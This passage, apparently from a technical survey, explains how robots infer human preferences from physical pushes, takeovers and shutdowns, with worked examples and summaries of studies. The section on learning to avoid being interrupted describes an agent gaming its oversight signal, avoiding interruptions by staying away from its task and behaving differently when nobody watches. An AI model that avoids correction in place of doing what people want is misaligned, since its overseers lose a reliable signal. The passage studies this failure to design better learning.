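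θ_new = θ̂ + α × [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

If the bent trajectory has more of some feature than the planned one, the robot raises the weight on that feature. It then plans a new trajectory with the new weights and follows it with the same spring-like controller. Because the weights apply everywhere, a push away from one obstacle also moves the arm away from the next one.

The constant α reflects how far the designer expects the weights to be from the current estimate. If the formula included β, the step would be α × β, so a designer who expects careless pushes can use a smaller α. The robot also updates at every time step while the person is pushing, treating each step as separate evidence. A slow push may therefore change the weights more than a quick shove with the same purpose. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) addresses a related weakness: earlier online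 methods ignore the connections between successive corrections, for example when someone's second push is only meant to repair the effects of her first.

### One update with two features

Suppose the coffee robot has an arm and is moving a mug across a desk with a laptop on it. Its features are clearance from the laptop and uprightness of the mug, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It starts with weights of 0 on clearance and 0.5 on uprightness, and plans a direct path over the laptop with a clearance of 0.3 and an uprightness of 0.9.

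The coffee drinker pushes the arm sideways. The bent trajectory has a clearance of 0.7, but her push has also tilted the mug a little, and uprightness falls to 0.8. With α = 2, the new weights are

- clearance: 0 + 2 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.8
- uprightness: 0.5 + 2 × (0.8 − 0.9) = 0.3

The robot now chooses between three plans. Each plan's score is the weighted sum of the two features minus a fixed penalty for the extra movement.

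| Plan | Clearance | Uprightness | Movement cost | Score before the push | Score after the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the laptop | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Around it, mug tilted | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Around it, mug upright | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.58 |

The push has taught the robot to avoid the laptop, as the coffee drinker wanted. It has also taught the robot to give less weight to avoiding spills, and the new plan tilts the mug much further than she did.

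### Comparing a learning arm with one that only yields

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on an arm with seven joints. Ten people from the Berkeley campus, all with technical backgrounds, worked with the arm both when it learned from pushes and when it used impedance control alone. The researchers told participants that part of the goal was to get the arm to do its job with as little pushing as possible.

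The arm carried a cup in three tasks and made a different mistake in each: it tilted the cup, lifted it too high or passed over a laptop. The researchers decided the right behaviour and showed participants both the planned path and the desired one. Everyone did each task twice with each arm, and the order of the arms varied between participants.

With the learning arm, people used less force, spent less time pushing and got a result closer to the desired path (p < 0.0001 for each). They also rated the arms on a seven-point scale, where higher is better:

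| What participants rated | Yielding arm | Learning arm | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| It understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 | < 0.0001 |
| It took little effort to correct | 1.25 | 5.10 | < 0.0001 |
| It worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 | < 0.0001 |
| I could anticipate its response | 4.90 | 4.70 | 0.82 |
| Its response didn't surprise me | 3.10 | 3.70 | 0.37 |

The learning arm was no more predictable than the other. One participant said that after a hard enough push it seemed to switch into another mode. Losey and colleagues describe a design choice that helps a little. The arm always replans from the start of the task instead of from its current position, so it keeps pulling towards its planned path and the person can feel where that path lies.

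The 120 attempts came from only ten people, so the p-values may overstate the evidence, but the differences are large. A more important limitation is that every push was deliberate and the arm's model always included the feature that needed correcting. Each task also had only one unknown weight, so a clumsy push couldn't make the arm learn a wrong value for a second one.

In simulations, Losey and colleagues tested whether the improvement came from learning the weights or just from bending the path. A robot that adopted each bent trajectory as its new plan, without updating any weights, needed more corrections than one that learned, which was avoiding the laptop on its own after four corrections. They also compared their fast method, which keeps a single estimate of the weights, with a slower one that keeps probabilities over the possible weights. When the simulated person behaved as the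 model assumes, normalised regret was 0.62 for the fast method and 0.55 for the slower one, so the robot lost little by using the fast method.

But a single estimate of the person's preferences hides how unsure the robot is. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, argue that a robot should also track this uncertainty and take it into account.

### Learning about one feature at a time

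It is hard to correct one feature of a seven-jointed arm's motion without disturbing others, so Losey and colleagues tried assuming that each push is meant to change a single feature. Ideally, the robot would work out how changing each weight would alter its best trajectory, then pick the weight whose effect most resembles the push. To save time, they instead update only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. The features must be on comparable scales for this rule to make sense.

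On the desk, the push changed clearance by 0.4 and uprightness by 0.1, so the robot updates only the weight on clearance and leaves the weight on uprightness at 0.5. Going around the laptop now scores 0.76 with the mug upright and 0.71 with it tilted, so the robot takes that route with the mug upright, as the coffee drinker wanted. If she also wants to change how it holds the mug, she can push again.

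In simulation, the rule made no difference when the person pushed perfectly. When the person tended to pull the arm towards their own body by accident, they had to correct a robot that used the rule in 3.56 time steps on average, and one that updated every weight in 5.24. With the second robot, they spent part of the extra effort undoing what it had wrongly learned.

The team then ran a study with twelve people. In one task, the arm carried a cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Participants used both update rules and knew which one the arm was using.

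| Result | Only the height was wrong | Height and angle were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | Better with one at a time |
| Final error in height | Worse with one at a time | Better with one at a time |
| Final error in cup angle | Better with one at a time | Better with one at a time |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one at a time | Fewer with one at a time |

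Participants also thought the arm was less likely to learn something they would have to undo when it used the one-at-a-time rule. But the rule improved what the arm had learned by the end of the task more than it improved how the task went. The two rules did not differ significantly in how long or how hard people pushed, or in the overall regret of the path the arm took.

Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule helps most when several things need correcting. Another possible reason for its poor result for height in the simpler task is that the largest change isn't always the intended one. If the coffee drinker's push had raised clearance by 0.2 and lowered uprightness by 0.3, the robot would have learned only that it may tilt the mug. Updating both weights would also have taught it something about the laptop.

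### When the person cares about something the robot can't represent

Both update rules assume that the push concerns one of the robot's features. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) considers someone who pushes the arm away because it is too close to her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people. The push also happens to lower the arm, so the robot infers that she wants it nearer the table. She has to push again to undo this, and the robot may misinterpret that push too.

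Keeping probabilities over the weights doesn't solve the problem, because the robot still only compares the hypotheses it has. It also needs a way to tell when none of them fits. Bobu and colleagues look for evidence of this in the push itself. Someone who wanted the arm lower would have pushed it down, but she pushed mostly sideways, which is an inefficient way to lower an arm.

To measure the waste, the robot calculates the gentlest push, u*, that would have produced the same change in its known features, and compares it with the actual push, u. Bobu and colleagues assume that the person first decides on the change she wants and then tends to choose an easy way to make it. The logarithm of the probability of her push is then approximately

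−β × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) × log β + a constant

where k is the number of forces she can vary, seven for an arm with seven joints. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the estimate

β̂ = k / (2 × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Suppose her sideways push has a squared size of 10, and a downward push of squared size 1 would have lowered the arm just as much. Then β̂ = 7 / (2 × 9), or about 0.4. If she had pushed almost straight down, with a squared size of 1.2, β̂ would be 17.5. In earlier sections, β described how reliable a person is, but here a low value can also mean that she is choosing well for a reason the robot doesn't know about.

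The robot converts β̂ into a probability p that the push concerned a known feature, using pushes from people whose purpose the researchers knew. It then takes only part of the usual step:

θ_new = θ̂ + α × w × [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

with

w = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

The term a measures how well the new weights explain the change in features, and b measures how well random variation around the planned trajectory explains it. Because a depends on the new weights, the robot must solve the equation numerically. (The paper uses costs instead of rewards, which reverses some signs.) If p is 0.1 and a and b are equal, then w is 0.1, and a step that would have raised the weight on closeness to the table by 0.6 raises it by 0.06. When p is 1, the formula reduces to the original update.

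Bobu and colleagues first checked the estimate on recorded pushes. Twelve people each pushed a robot arm to correct its distance from the table, its distance from them or the angle of its cup. The researchers then ran the calculation with different features removed from the robot's list. β̂ was significantly higher when the list included the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017), and close to zero when it didn't. Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still changed the listed ones noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things nobody meant to teach it.

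In a second study, twelve people corrected an arm that either took the full step every time or adjusted the step to β̂. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the adjusted version had significantly lower regret (p = 0.001), and participants reported less unintended learning. When it had the feature, regret did not differ significantly. With so few participants, the study can't rule out that the adjustment raises regret in this case, but any increase was too small to detect.

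The robot in these studies learned to ignore a push it couldn't explain. It did not learn to keep away from the person's body, and couldn't have done so without a new feature. β̂ can also be misleadingly high or low. Someone might push the arm straight down because it is blocking her view of the television. Her push is an efficient way to bring the arm closer to the table, so β̂ is high and the robot confidently infers that she wants it there. If someone does want the arm lower but pushes clumsily, β̂ is low and the robot learns too little.

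In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially if it has many hypotheses to choose from. More feedback helps, because each push may fit some hypothesis while no single hypothesis fits them all. They also apply the idea to demonstrations. When a simulated person demonstrated how to keep a cup away from her body, a robot with no feature for that distance spread its probabilities almost evenly over all the weights it considered, and put β at the lowest values available. When a real person imperfectly demonstrated a feature the robot did have, it still found the right weights, with a moderately high β.

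### When to treat part of a push as noise

Part of a push is noise if it would have been the same whatever the person wanted. In the desk example, a designer could test this by asking people to move the mug away from the laptop, telling some that spills matter and others that the mug is empty. If both groups tilt the mug by about 0.1, the tilt is a side effect of pushing an arm, and the robot should learn nothing from it. If the people told that spills matter keep the mug almost level, a tilt of 0.1 is evidence that the person doesn't mind spills, and the robot would lose information by ignoring it.

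Such a test may also show that the usual side effect has a typical size. A robot that expects a tilt of 0.1 can ignore a tilt of that size and still respond to one of 0.5. The one-at-a-time rule is cruder because it discards every change except the largest, but it needs no calibration data. It is reasonable when people can easily push again and the features are few and on similar scales. The estimate β̂ is more useful when the designer doubts that the list of features is complete. Bobu and colleagues calculate it separately for each feature, so a robot can learn from the sideways part of a push while largely ignoring the tilt.

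Treating a push as noise should affect only what the robot learns about the weights. The arm should still yield to the force, and the robot should keep a record of the push. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working close to a person may dismiss a correction it can't explain and carry on, but that is a poor policy if the person was pushing the arm away from their face. For tasks that people and robots do together, they suggest that the robot stop and ask. This seems the better default whenever an unexplained push could be about safety or such pushes recur at the same point in a task.

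A good question would also help the person supply what is missing. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) proposes that a robot should name the features it has misunderstood when it asks for new demonstrations. The hypothesis is that this works better than showing people the robot's mistakes and leaving them to diagnose the problem.

The person may also decide to leave the arm alone and move the laptop instead. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) points out that the methods that build on Bajcsy and colleagues' work learn only when the person displaces the robot, and it adds changes to the scene as a second kind of correction.

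## Reading when and how a person takes over

In a takeover, a person drives the robot for a while, perhaps with a joystick, and then hands back control, whereas someone who pushes the robot's arm leaves the robot in control. The person taking over chooses how to use the controls and when to step in. Until then, she is also choosing to leave the robot alone.

Many training methods use only what the person does with the controls. HG-DAgger, a popular method from 2019, trains the robot to copy her actions in the situations where she took over. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) repeats a warning from earlier research that a robot trained this way can learn to correct its mistakes without learning to avoid them. If the person always takes over at the edge of the rug and steers the coffee robot round it, the robot learns to turn at the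 edge but not to set off in a different direction.

### Stepping in when the gain exceeds the effort

In *MILE* (model-based intervention learning), Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) model a person's decision to step in. Their example is a household robot rushing towards a glass jar at the edge of a worktop. A person who expects the robot to hit the jar will probably step in. She is less likely to do so if the jar is plastic, or if she expects the robot to steer clear.

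The model has three steps:

1. She has in mind an action a that she would take herself. It follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, and π_h(a | s) is its probability in situation s.
2. She predicts what the robot will do. She has to guess, because the robot doesn't announce each action before taking it. Her guess is her mental model of the robot, and Q̂(s) is the average value of the actions she expects from it.
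3. She steps in if her own action is better than this average by more than the effort of taking over, c, give or take some random error.

Together these give

P(takeover | s) = Σ π_h(a | s) × Φ(Q(s, a) − Q̂(s) − c)

The sum runs over all her possible actions. Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect after action a, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the gain matches the effort.

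Suppose the coffee robot is about to cross the rug, the person knows it, and c is 1. Under B (the rug must stay clean), the detour is worth 3 points more than crossing, and the formula gives a 0.91 probability of a takeover. Under A (the rug does not matter) the probability is 0.11, and under C (the errand is unwanted) it is 0.70. If she first has to find the controller, which raises c to 3, the probability under B drops to 0.39.

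The table starts from the usual priors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. In the first two rows, she takes over and steers round the rug.

| What the robot learns from | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her steering only | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Her steering and her decision to step in | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Her decision to leave the robot alone | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

(The last row does not add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.)

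Someone who doesn't mind the rug might choose the detour about a quarter of the time if she had to drive anyway, but she would hardly ever take over to do so. A robot that ignores this still takes the detour next time, but it would go back to crossing the rug given evidence of only 2.5 to 1 in favour of A. A robot that also uses her decision to step in would need evidence of more than 100 to 1.

Korkmaz and Bıyık simplify this calculation by multiplying the probability of her action by the overall probability of a takeover, as though the action she had in mind did not affect whether she stepped in. In this example, their shortcut would give B 0.83 instead of 0.96.

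### How MILE learns from takeovers

MILE trains the robot's behaviour directly and doesn't compute probabilities for different reward functions. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between their log probabilities. Korkmaz and Bıyık can therefore replace Q in the formula with the person's preferred policy (her rule for choosing actions).

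One neural network represents this policy and another represents her mental model. Every time step, with or without a takeover, updates both networks according to how well they predicted whether she would step in. Her actions during takeovers update only the policy network. The two kinds of error have equal weight. After training, the robot uses only the policy network.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on a robot arm that had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. The arm started with behaviour learned from 120 demonstrations, which was not good enough to finish the task. After four rounds of three supervised attempts each, it succeeded 80 percent of the time, while methods based on copying improved little. MILE also did well in simulation, but the simulated experts stepped in according to MILE's own formula, which gave it an advantage.

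In a study with ten people, the formula predicted takeovers better than a rule that always predicted no takeover, and better than an ordinary neural network trained on earlier rounds. Participants watched the robot make three attempts before they started, so they had a fair idea of what it would do. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that they assume the person has an accurate mental model of the robot. They also acknowledge that the formula ignores what led up to a decision, such as a person waiting to see whether the robot will recover.

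### Stepping in when progress stalls

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) reports that people's decisions to correct a robot appeared to depend on its path so far as well as its current state. The timing of a correction helped the robot guess the person's goal early, but added little once she had moved the gripper to its final position.

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) looked for the pattern in that history. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks while it learned, which produced about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers separately trained a reference robot to do each task well and used it to estimate each situation's value V, roughly how close the arm was to success.

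The value of the robot's latest action, relative to the best one available, was nearly the same whether or not someone stepped in. Progress over the preceding steps did differ. Takeovers tended to follow periods in which V had levelled off or fallen. The team's model is therefore

P(takeover) = α if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

δ is the least progress the person will tolerate, and α and β are probabilities, with α larger than β. This β is not the rationality coefficient. The team chose k and δ to fit part of the human data and tested the model on the rest.

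| Model of when people step in | Share of predicted takeovers that happened | Share of real takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the observed rate | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| The latest action was poor | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Progress has stalled | 0.18 | 0.61 |

The progress model was the best of the three, but more than four in five of its predictions were false alarms. The test did not include MILE's formula. The instructions may also have influenced the result, because participants were supposed to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress.

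Wang uses the history to train two value functions on each correction. The first learns from when the person intervened, assuming that the robot's behaviour got worse at every step before then. The second learns from what the person did, treating their path as better than the robot's plan at each of 30 matched points.

In the runs Wang used to choose the settings, the value function based on content was better at inferring the goal, with an error of 0.07 against 0.16 for the one based on timing, on a scale where 0 is perfect. The timing-based function was better at predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.18. Using both gave good results on both tasks, but was not significantly better than the stronger function on either.

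When Wang shuffled the order of the values before a takeover, predictions got worse for five of the six models, so the trend in the values helped predict takeovers. Using both value functions together also outperformed a version of MILE that Wang had adapted to learn values. But all the recordings ended in a correction, so the results show how well the models predict when a person will step in, but not whether she will. Wang hasn't yet used the learned values to train a robot.

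### How good the person's steering is

Copying a person's actions makes sense only if she steers well, and Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people often don't. After an average takeover action, the reference robot would have needed 3.16 times as many steps to finish as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30 percent of takeovers, the person left the robot further from success than when she stepped in.

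Some of the gap between people and robots came from differences in method. A person might grasp an object from the left when the robot was learning to grasp it from the right, though both ways work. If the robot copies her strictly, it may mix the two.

Their training method, Q-OIL, therefore treats her actions as suggestions. The robot gets a reward for finishing the task and a small bonus for actions like hers. A separate estimate of long-term value leaves out the bonus. Otherwise, the bonus would also raise the value of the situations that led up to a takeover, and the coffee robot might learn to drive at the rug because someone then steers it away.

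Q-OIL did better than five other ways of learning from takeovers in tests with four people on two simulated tasks. In one task, a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. Q-OIL succeeded in 50 percent of attempts, while a method that combined copying with ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in none. Q-OIL also needed 17 takeovers during training instead of 36. But it needs a success signal, so the designer has to specify the goal in advance, and the takeovers only help the robot reach it.

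### Showing the person what the robot will do

MILE has to estimate what the person expects the robot to do. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) instead show the person a prediction of what the robot will do. Their driving simulator draws the car's predicted path for the next ten steps, or one second, and the person takes over if the path leads to a crash or off the road.

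A takeover at this point prevents the dangerous situations, so the robot gets no examples of what to do in them. Cai and colleagues use the predicted path to make up for this. If the person chooses action a_h when the robot was about to take a_n, the robot records that a_h is better than a_n in the current situation and in each of the next L situations on the predicted path. It then learns from these preferences and also copies the person's actions.

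The choice of L involves a trade-off. Suppose the coffee drinker turns the robot left just before the rug. Turning left would probably still be right one step further on, but several steps later it might send the robot into a table leg. Cai and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the gap in performance between the person and the robot is at most of the order of

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

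ε is the error left over from training. δ_dist measures how much the situations in the preference data differ from those the robot will meet, and it falls as L grows. δ_pref measures how much the recorded preferences differ from what the person would have chosen in those situations, and it rises with L. In the driving task, L = 4 worked best.

After 10,000 training steps with a human supervisor, who drove 2,900 of them, the car completed 76 percent of test drives. With the best competing method, it completed 46 percent, and she drove 4,900 steps. Cai and colleagues then used a simulated expert to find out which parts of the method mattered.

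| What the robot learned from | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Copying the expert's actions | 0.42 |
| Copying the expert's action at the predicted situations too, without the rejected action | 0.36 |
| Preferences at the predicted situations only | 0.04 |
| Copying and preferences together | 0.81 |

A robot that only copied the expert's action achieved about half of the possible success. Copying the action in more situations helped only if the robot also learned which action the expert had rejected.

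The display's prediction assumes that the car repeats its current action for the whole second, so the person may step in to prevent something the car would not have done. All the tests took place in simulation. Cai and colleagues also assume that the person always knows and performs the best correction, which conflicts with what Teegavarapu and colleagues measured.

### Choosing between the models

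| Model | Why the person steps in | What her steering shows |
|---|---|---|
| Korkmaz and Bıyık | Her action is better than what she expects from the robot by more than the effort | Roughly the best action |
| Cai and colleagues | The predicted path leads to failure | The best action now and for a few more steps |
| Wang | The robot's behaviour has been getting worse | Something better than the robot's plan |
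| Teegavarapu and colleagues | The robot has made too little progress lately | An action worth trying |

The evidence so far favours a model that has memory and treats the person's steering as imperfect. Most of that evidence comes from robots moving objects around a table, where a stalled robot is a nuisance but not a danger. A driver who sees a child run into the road will take over at once, without waiting for a trend in the car's behaviour. Unlike MILE, the models with memory also leave out what the person expects the robot to do, so they can't represent someone who trusts the robot too much. A designer who needs both memory and expectations would have to combine the two approaches, for example by letting the person's mental model of the robot depend on its recent behaviour.

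### Learning to avoid being interrupted

RLIF, a simpler method by Luo and others, treats each takeover as a penalty and leaves out the person's reasons. The robot gets a reward of −1 whenever someone takes over and 0 otherwise. It learns to avoid takeovers, which is not always the same as doing what the person wants.

Pronovost and colleagues work out when the two agree. Every way of behaving produces a distribution d over situations and actions. If φ(s, a) is the probability that the person steps in when the robot takes action a in situation s, the average rate of interruption is

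I(d) = Σ d(s, a) × φ(s, a)

The possible distributions form a many-sided solid. Because I(d) is linear, the distributions with the fewest interruptions make up one of its faces, which can be as small as a single corner. If the person steps in whenever the robot departs from the best behaviour, the face contains only that behaviour. If she steps in over just one bad action, the face contains many behaviours, some of them useless.

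The relevant measure of the face's size is the largest difference in true reward between any two of its points. Suppose the coffee drinker wants a clean rug and steps in only when the robot is about to cross it. The robot can avoid takeovers by taking the detour, which is worth 1, or by never leaving the kitchen, which is worth 0, so the difference is 1. If she also steps in when the robot stays too long in the kitchen, the detour is the only way to avoid takeovers, and a robot that avoids them will do what she wants.

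In one experiment, a simulated expert interrupted a spacecraft only when it descended too fast near the ground. The craft trained with RLIF avoided interruptions by staying away from the ground. The interruption count alone would have made this look like a success, so Pronovost and colleagues also measured how well each craft did its task with no expert present.

Their own method, RIFT, adds a small penalty for departing from the robot's earlier behaviour, learned from demonstrations, so it picks a way of avoiding interruption that is close to what the robot did before. With RIFT, the craft learned to land. The improvement depends on the earlier behaviour containing information that the interruptions lack. When the team started from behaviour trained only to avoid interruptions, which succeeded nearly half the time, RIFT hardly changed it. They also prove that no fixed rule for choosing a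 point on the face is best for every reward function.

The two goals also lead to different behavior when nobody is watching. If the coffee drinker is out of the house, φ is zero everywhere, so a robot that only avoids interruptions has no reason to keep off the rug. A robot that has inferred B still takes the detour, because crossing is worth −2 to her even when she is away.

### Late, absent, trusting and impatient people

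A takeover reaches a robot that makes 30 decisions a second 6 to 24 steps late, given the reaction times that MacGlashan and colleagues allowed for. If the robot attributes the takeover to its latest action, it will often pick the wrong one. Pronovost and colleagues tested this and other faults on simulated experts. The table gives the share of successful attempts.

| Fault in the simulated expert | RLIF | RIFT |
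|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62–0.66 | 0.99 |
| Steps in 8 steps late | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Steps in 32 steps late | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Misses 90 percent of the steps that call for a takeover | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| Misses 99 percent of them | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Steps in without cause in 80 percent of attempts | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Steps in without cause in 99 percent of attempts | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The RLIF figures are imprecise, with margins of error of around 0.2 in most rows. RIFT works well despite delay because it stays close to behaviour that was already fairly good. But the team trained for 2.5 million steps, which a person would have to watch for 69 hours at ten steps a second.

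The simulated expert's lapses were also independent of each other, which makes inattention look less harmful than it is. If a robot misbehaves for 20 steps and the expert has a 90 percent chance of missing each one, the expert still has an 88 percent chance of catching at least one. But a person who has gone to answer the door misses all 20. A camera that shows whether the person is facing the robot would help the robot decide how much to infer when she doesn't intervene.

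Over-trust is harder to detect because the person may be watching closely. Suppose she wants a clean rug, and the robot has gone round it for the past week. This morning it is about to cross the rug, but she expects it to go round again. In MILE's formula, the probability that she takes over falls from 0.91 to 0.12, almost the same as for someone who knows the robot will cross and doesn't mind. If she stays silent and the robot assumes she knew its plan, it gives B a probability of 0.03. If it accounts for her expectation, it gives B 0.27. Displaying the planned path, as Cai and colleagues do, should reduce the problem as long as she looks at the display.

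An impatient person may take over when the robot is doing the right thing. For example, the robot might pause in the hall to let a toddler pass. The coffee drinker can't see the child from her chair, so she takes over and drives the robot on. A robot that treats takeovers as penalties will learn not to pause. The progress model in Q-OIL would predict this takeover but can't distinguish it from one prompted by danger, because a value that has levelled off and one that is falling can both count as too little progress.

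How the person steers after taking over helps show whether she objects to the robot's route or only to its speed. She probably has no objection to the route if she continues along it faster, but probably does if she backs away or turns off it. The designer can check this by having the robot pause at harmless places along a route she has already approved. If she takes over there as often as elsewhere, many of her takeovers are about speed, and the robot should not treat them as evidence about rugs.

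## Reading a shutdown

Unlike taking over a robot, pressing its off switch doesn't show it what the person would do instead. Pronovost and colleagues describe an intervention as a sign that a behaviour should not continue, with no indication of what should replace it. A robot can still learn from a stop, but it needs a good deal of information about the circumstances, including whether the press had anything to do with its plan.

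### Comparing a halted path with a finished one

Under the grounding that Jeon and colleagues use, a press means that the person prefers a trajectory in which the robot stands still from then on to the planned one. Suppose the robot is in state s_t when the person presses the switch, and that the reward of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards of its states. The two trajectories are identical up to that moment, so the difference between them is

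r(off) − r(continue) = Σ [r(s_t) − r(s_k)]

The sum runs over the remaining steps k of the plan. The steps the robot took before the press cancel out, so under this grounding a stop is evidence only about the remaining steps.

The robot learns from a shutdown about the total value of the rest of its plan, but not about the value of each part. Suppose the coffee robot still has to cross the rug, roll past a sleeping baby and hand over the coffee, which is worth 1 point. If crossing the rug is worth −3 to the person and the baby stays asleep, the rest of the plan is worth −2. If the rug doesn't matter but the robot wakes the baby, which is worth −3, the total is also −2. With β = 1 and standing still worth 0, she presses the switch with probability 0.88 in both cases. The robot can infer that something ahead was bad, but not whether it was the rug or the noise.

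Standing still is not always worth 0, either. If the robot halts halfway across the rug, it stays parked there. Someone who wants a clean rug might prefer to let it finish crossing, so a robot using this grounding could treat a stop on the rug as evidence that she doesn't mind it being there. In practice, she would probably press the switch and then carry the robot off. A designer should therefore ground "off" in what people usually do after a press, which may include moving the robot.

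A stop can also be a reaction to what has already happened. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model an observer, such as a passenger in a self-driving car, who keeps a running total of everything she has disliked. If c_t is the hidden cost of step t, the probability that she ends the ride at step h is

P(stop at step h) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − Σ c_t))

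where the sum covers every step up to h. The constant b sets how often she stops a ride that has given her nothing to dislike. Costs can be negative, so good driving can make up for an earlier mistake.

One stop still doesn't show which step led to it, but data from many rides can. Every step without a stop is also evidence. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated cost of an action shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the car has taken that action in the same situation. Learning is harder when the passenger almost always or almost never ends the ride, because one more mistake barely changes the probability of a stop. Their method learned significantly better than several alternatives, including a direct penalty for each stop. They also tested it on stops collected from people in a driving game.

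The two models link a shutdown to different parts of the trip. Jeon and colleagues' model suits someone who sees the rug coming, while the running total suits a passenger who has had enough of sharp braking. A designer can choose between them by sending the robot past the same hazard many times and checking whether people tend to stop it before the hazard or after.

### Choosing the switch over a push

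In the rug example, the person chooses among "off", "push" and "nothing" in a single step. In an appendix, Jeon and colleagues instead propose a two-stage model they call meta-choice. The person first picks a kind of feedback, such as switching the robot off or correcting it, and then picks a signal of that kind.

Let C_i be the choice set for kind i. Let V_i(r) be the average reward she can expect from using that kind, allowing for the mistakes she tends to make with it. The probability that she picks kind i is

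P(C_i | r) = exp(β₀ × V_i(r)) / Σ exp(β₀ × V_j(r))

where the sum runs over every kind j that she could have used. The probability of a particular signal c is then

P(c | r) = Σ P(c | r, C_i) × P(C_i | r)

where the sum runs over the kinds that include c. The first factor is the usual Boltzmann formula, with a separate β for each kind. The new coefficient β₀ measures how reliably she picks the right kind. Someone can be good at one stage and poor at the other, for example if she rightly decides to push a heavy arm but then pushes it clumsily.

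In the rug example, suppose she can reach for the switch or for the robot, and can still leave the robot alone after either choice. With β = 1 in the second stage, under B (the rug must stay clean), reaching for the switch is worth −0.24 on average and reaching for the robot is worth 0.86. At β₀ = 1, she therefore reaches for the switch 25 percent of the time. Under C (the errand is unwanted), she reaches for it 85 percent of the time, because a push would not help.

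| β₀ | A, B, C after a stop | Best act on the next errand | A, B, C after a push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24, 0.51, 0.25 | Take the detour | 0.44, 0.44, 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.26, 0.27, 0.47 | Stay off | 0.38, 0.59, 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.34, 0.01, 0.66 | Stay off | 0.31, 0.69, 0.00 |

(One row does not add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.)

When β₀ = 0, the robot learns nothing from which control she chooses, so it interprets a stop as it would if the switch were the only control. At higher values of β₀, a stop suggests that no correction would have helped, and a push suggests that she wants the coffee.

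Jeon and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid world with a goal and lava. The simulated person could switch the robot off or correct its path. One robot learned only from the feedback it received, while another also considered the kind of feedback the person had passed up. In one layout every correction led through lava, so switching the robot off was the better choice, and the second robot became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout a correction was better, and the second robot inferred from the person's decision not to switch it off that reaching the goal mattered.

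The researchers measured regret in environments the robots had not seen. The two robots did equally well at β₀ = 0, and the second robot's advantage grew as β₀ rose.

They then gave the robot a wrong value of β₀ and averaged the results over 50 randomly chosen reward functions. When the person's β₀ was at least moderate (2.5 or more), the wrong value barely distorted the robot's beliefs. When the person's β₀ was 0 and the robot assumed she chose carefully between kinds of feedback, its beliefs were far off and its regret was high. Jeon and colleagues conclude that a robot should drop the first stage if it finds a person is poor at choosing between kinds of feedback.

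The coffee drinker could easily be such a person. Suppose she wants a clean rug and always uses the switch because it is beside her chair. B is then true, but after one stop, a robot that assumes β₀ = 5 lowers the probability of B from 0.2 to about 0.005. A robot that leaves out the first stage raises it from 0.2 to 0.51.

Part of this error comes from ignoring effort. Jeon and colleagues mention including it as a possible extension. If walking over to correct the robot loses her 1 point, then at β₀ = 5 the probability that she reaches for the switch under B rises from 0.4 percent to 38 percent. A robot that accounted for this would give B a probability of 0.28 after a stop. The designer should therefore estimate how much effort each control takes before estimating β₀, or the robot may treat a choice made for convenience as a judgement about its plan.

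All these experiments used simulated people, so they don't show how carefully real users choose between a switch and a push.

### Stops that have nothing to do with the plan

People also stop robots because the doorbell rings, because an engineer needs to change a battery, or because someone has leaned on the button by accident. The Boltzmann model allows for mistakes but makes them less likely when they are worse for the person, whereas a doorbell rings just as often whatever the person thinks of what the robot is doing.

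Software provides some evidence on how common such stops are. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classifies the reasons people interrupted Claude Code, a program that writes and runs code, on 500,000 occasions. In 32 percent of cases, the person wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, the program was slow, stuck or doing too much. People already had enough help to go on alone in 7 percent of cases, wanted to take the next step themselves in another 7 percent, and had changed their requirements in 5 percent.

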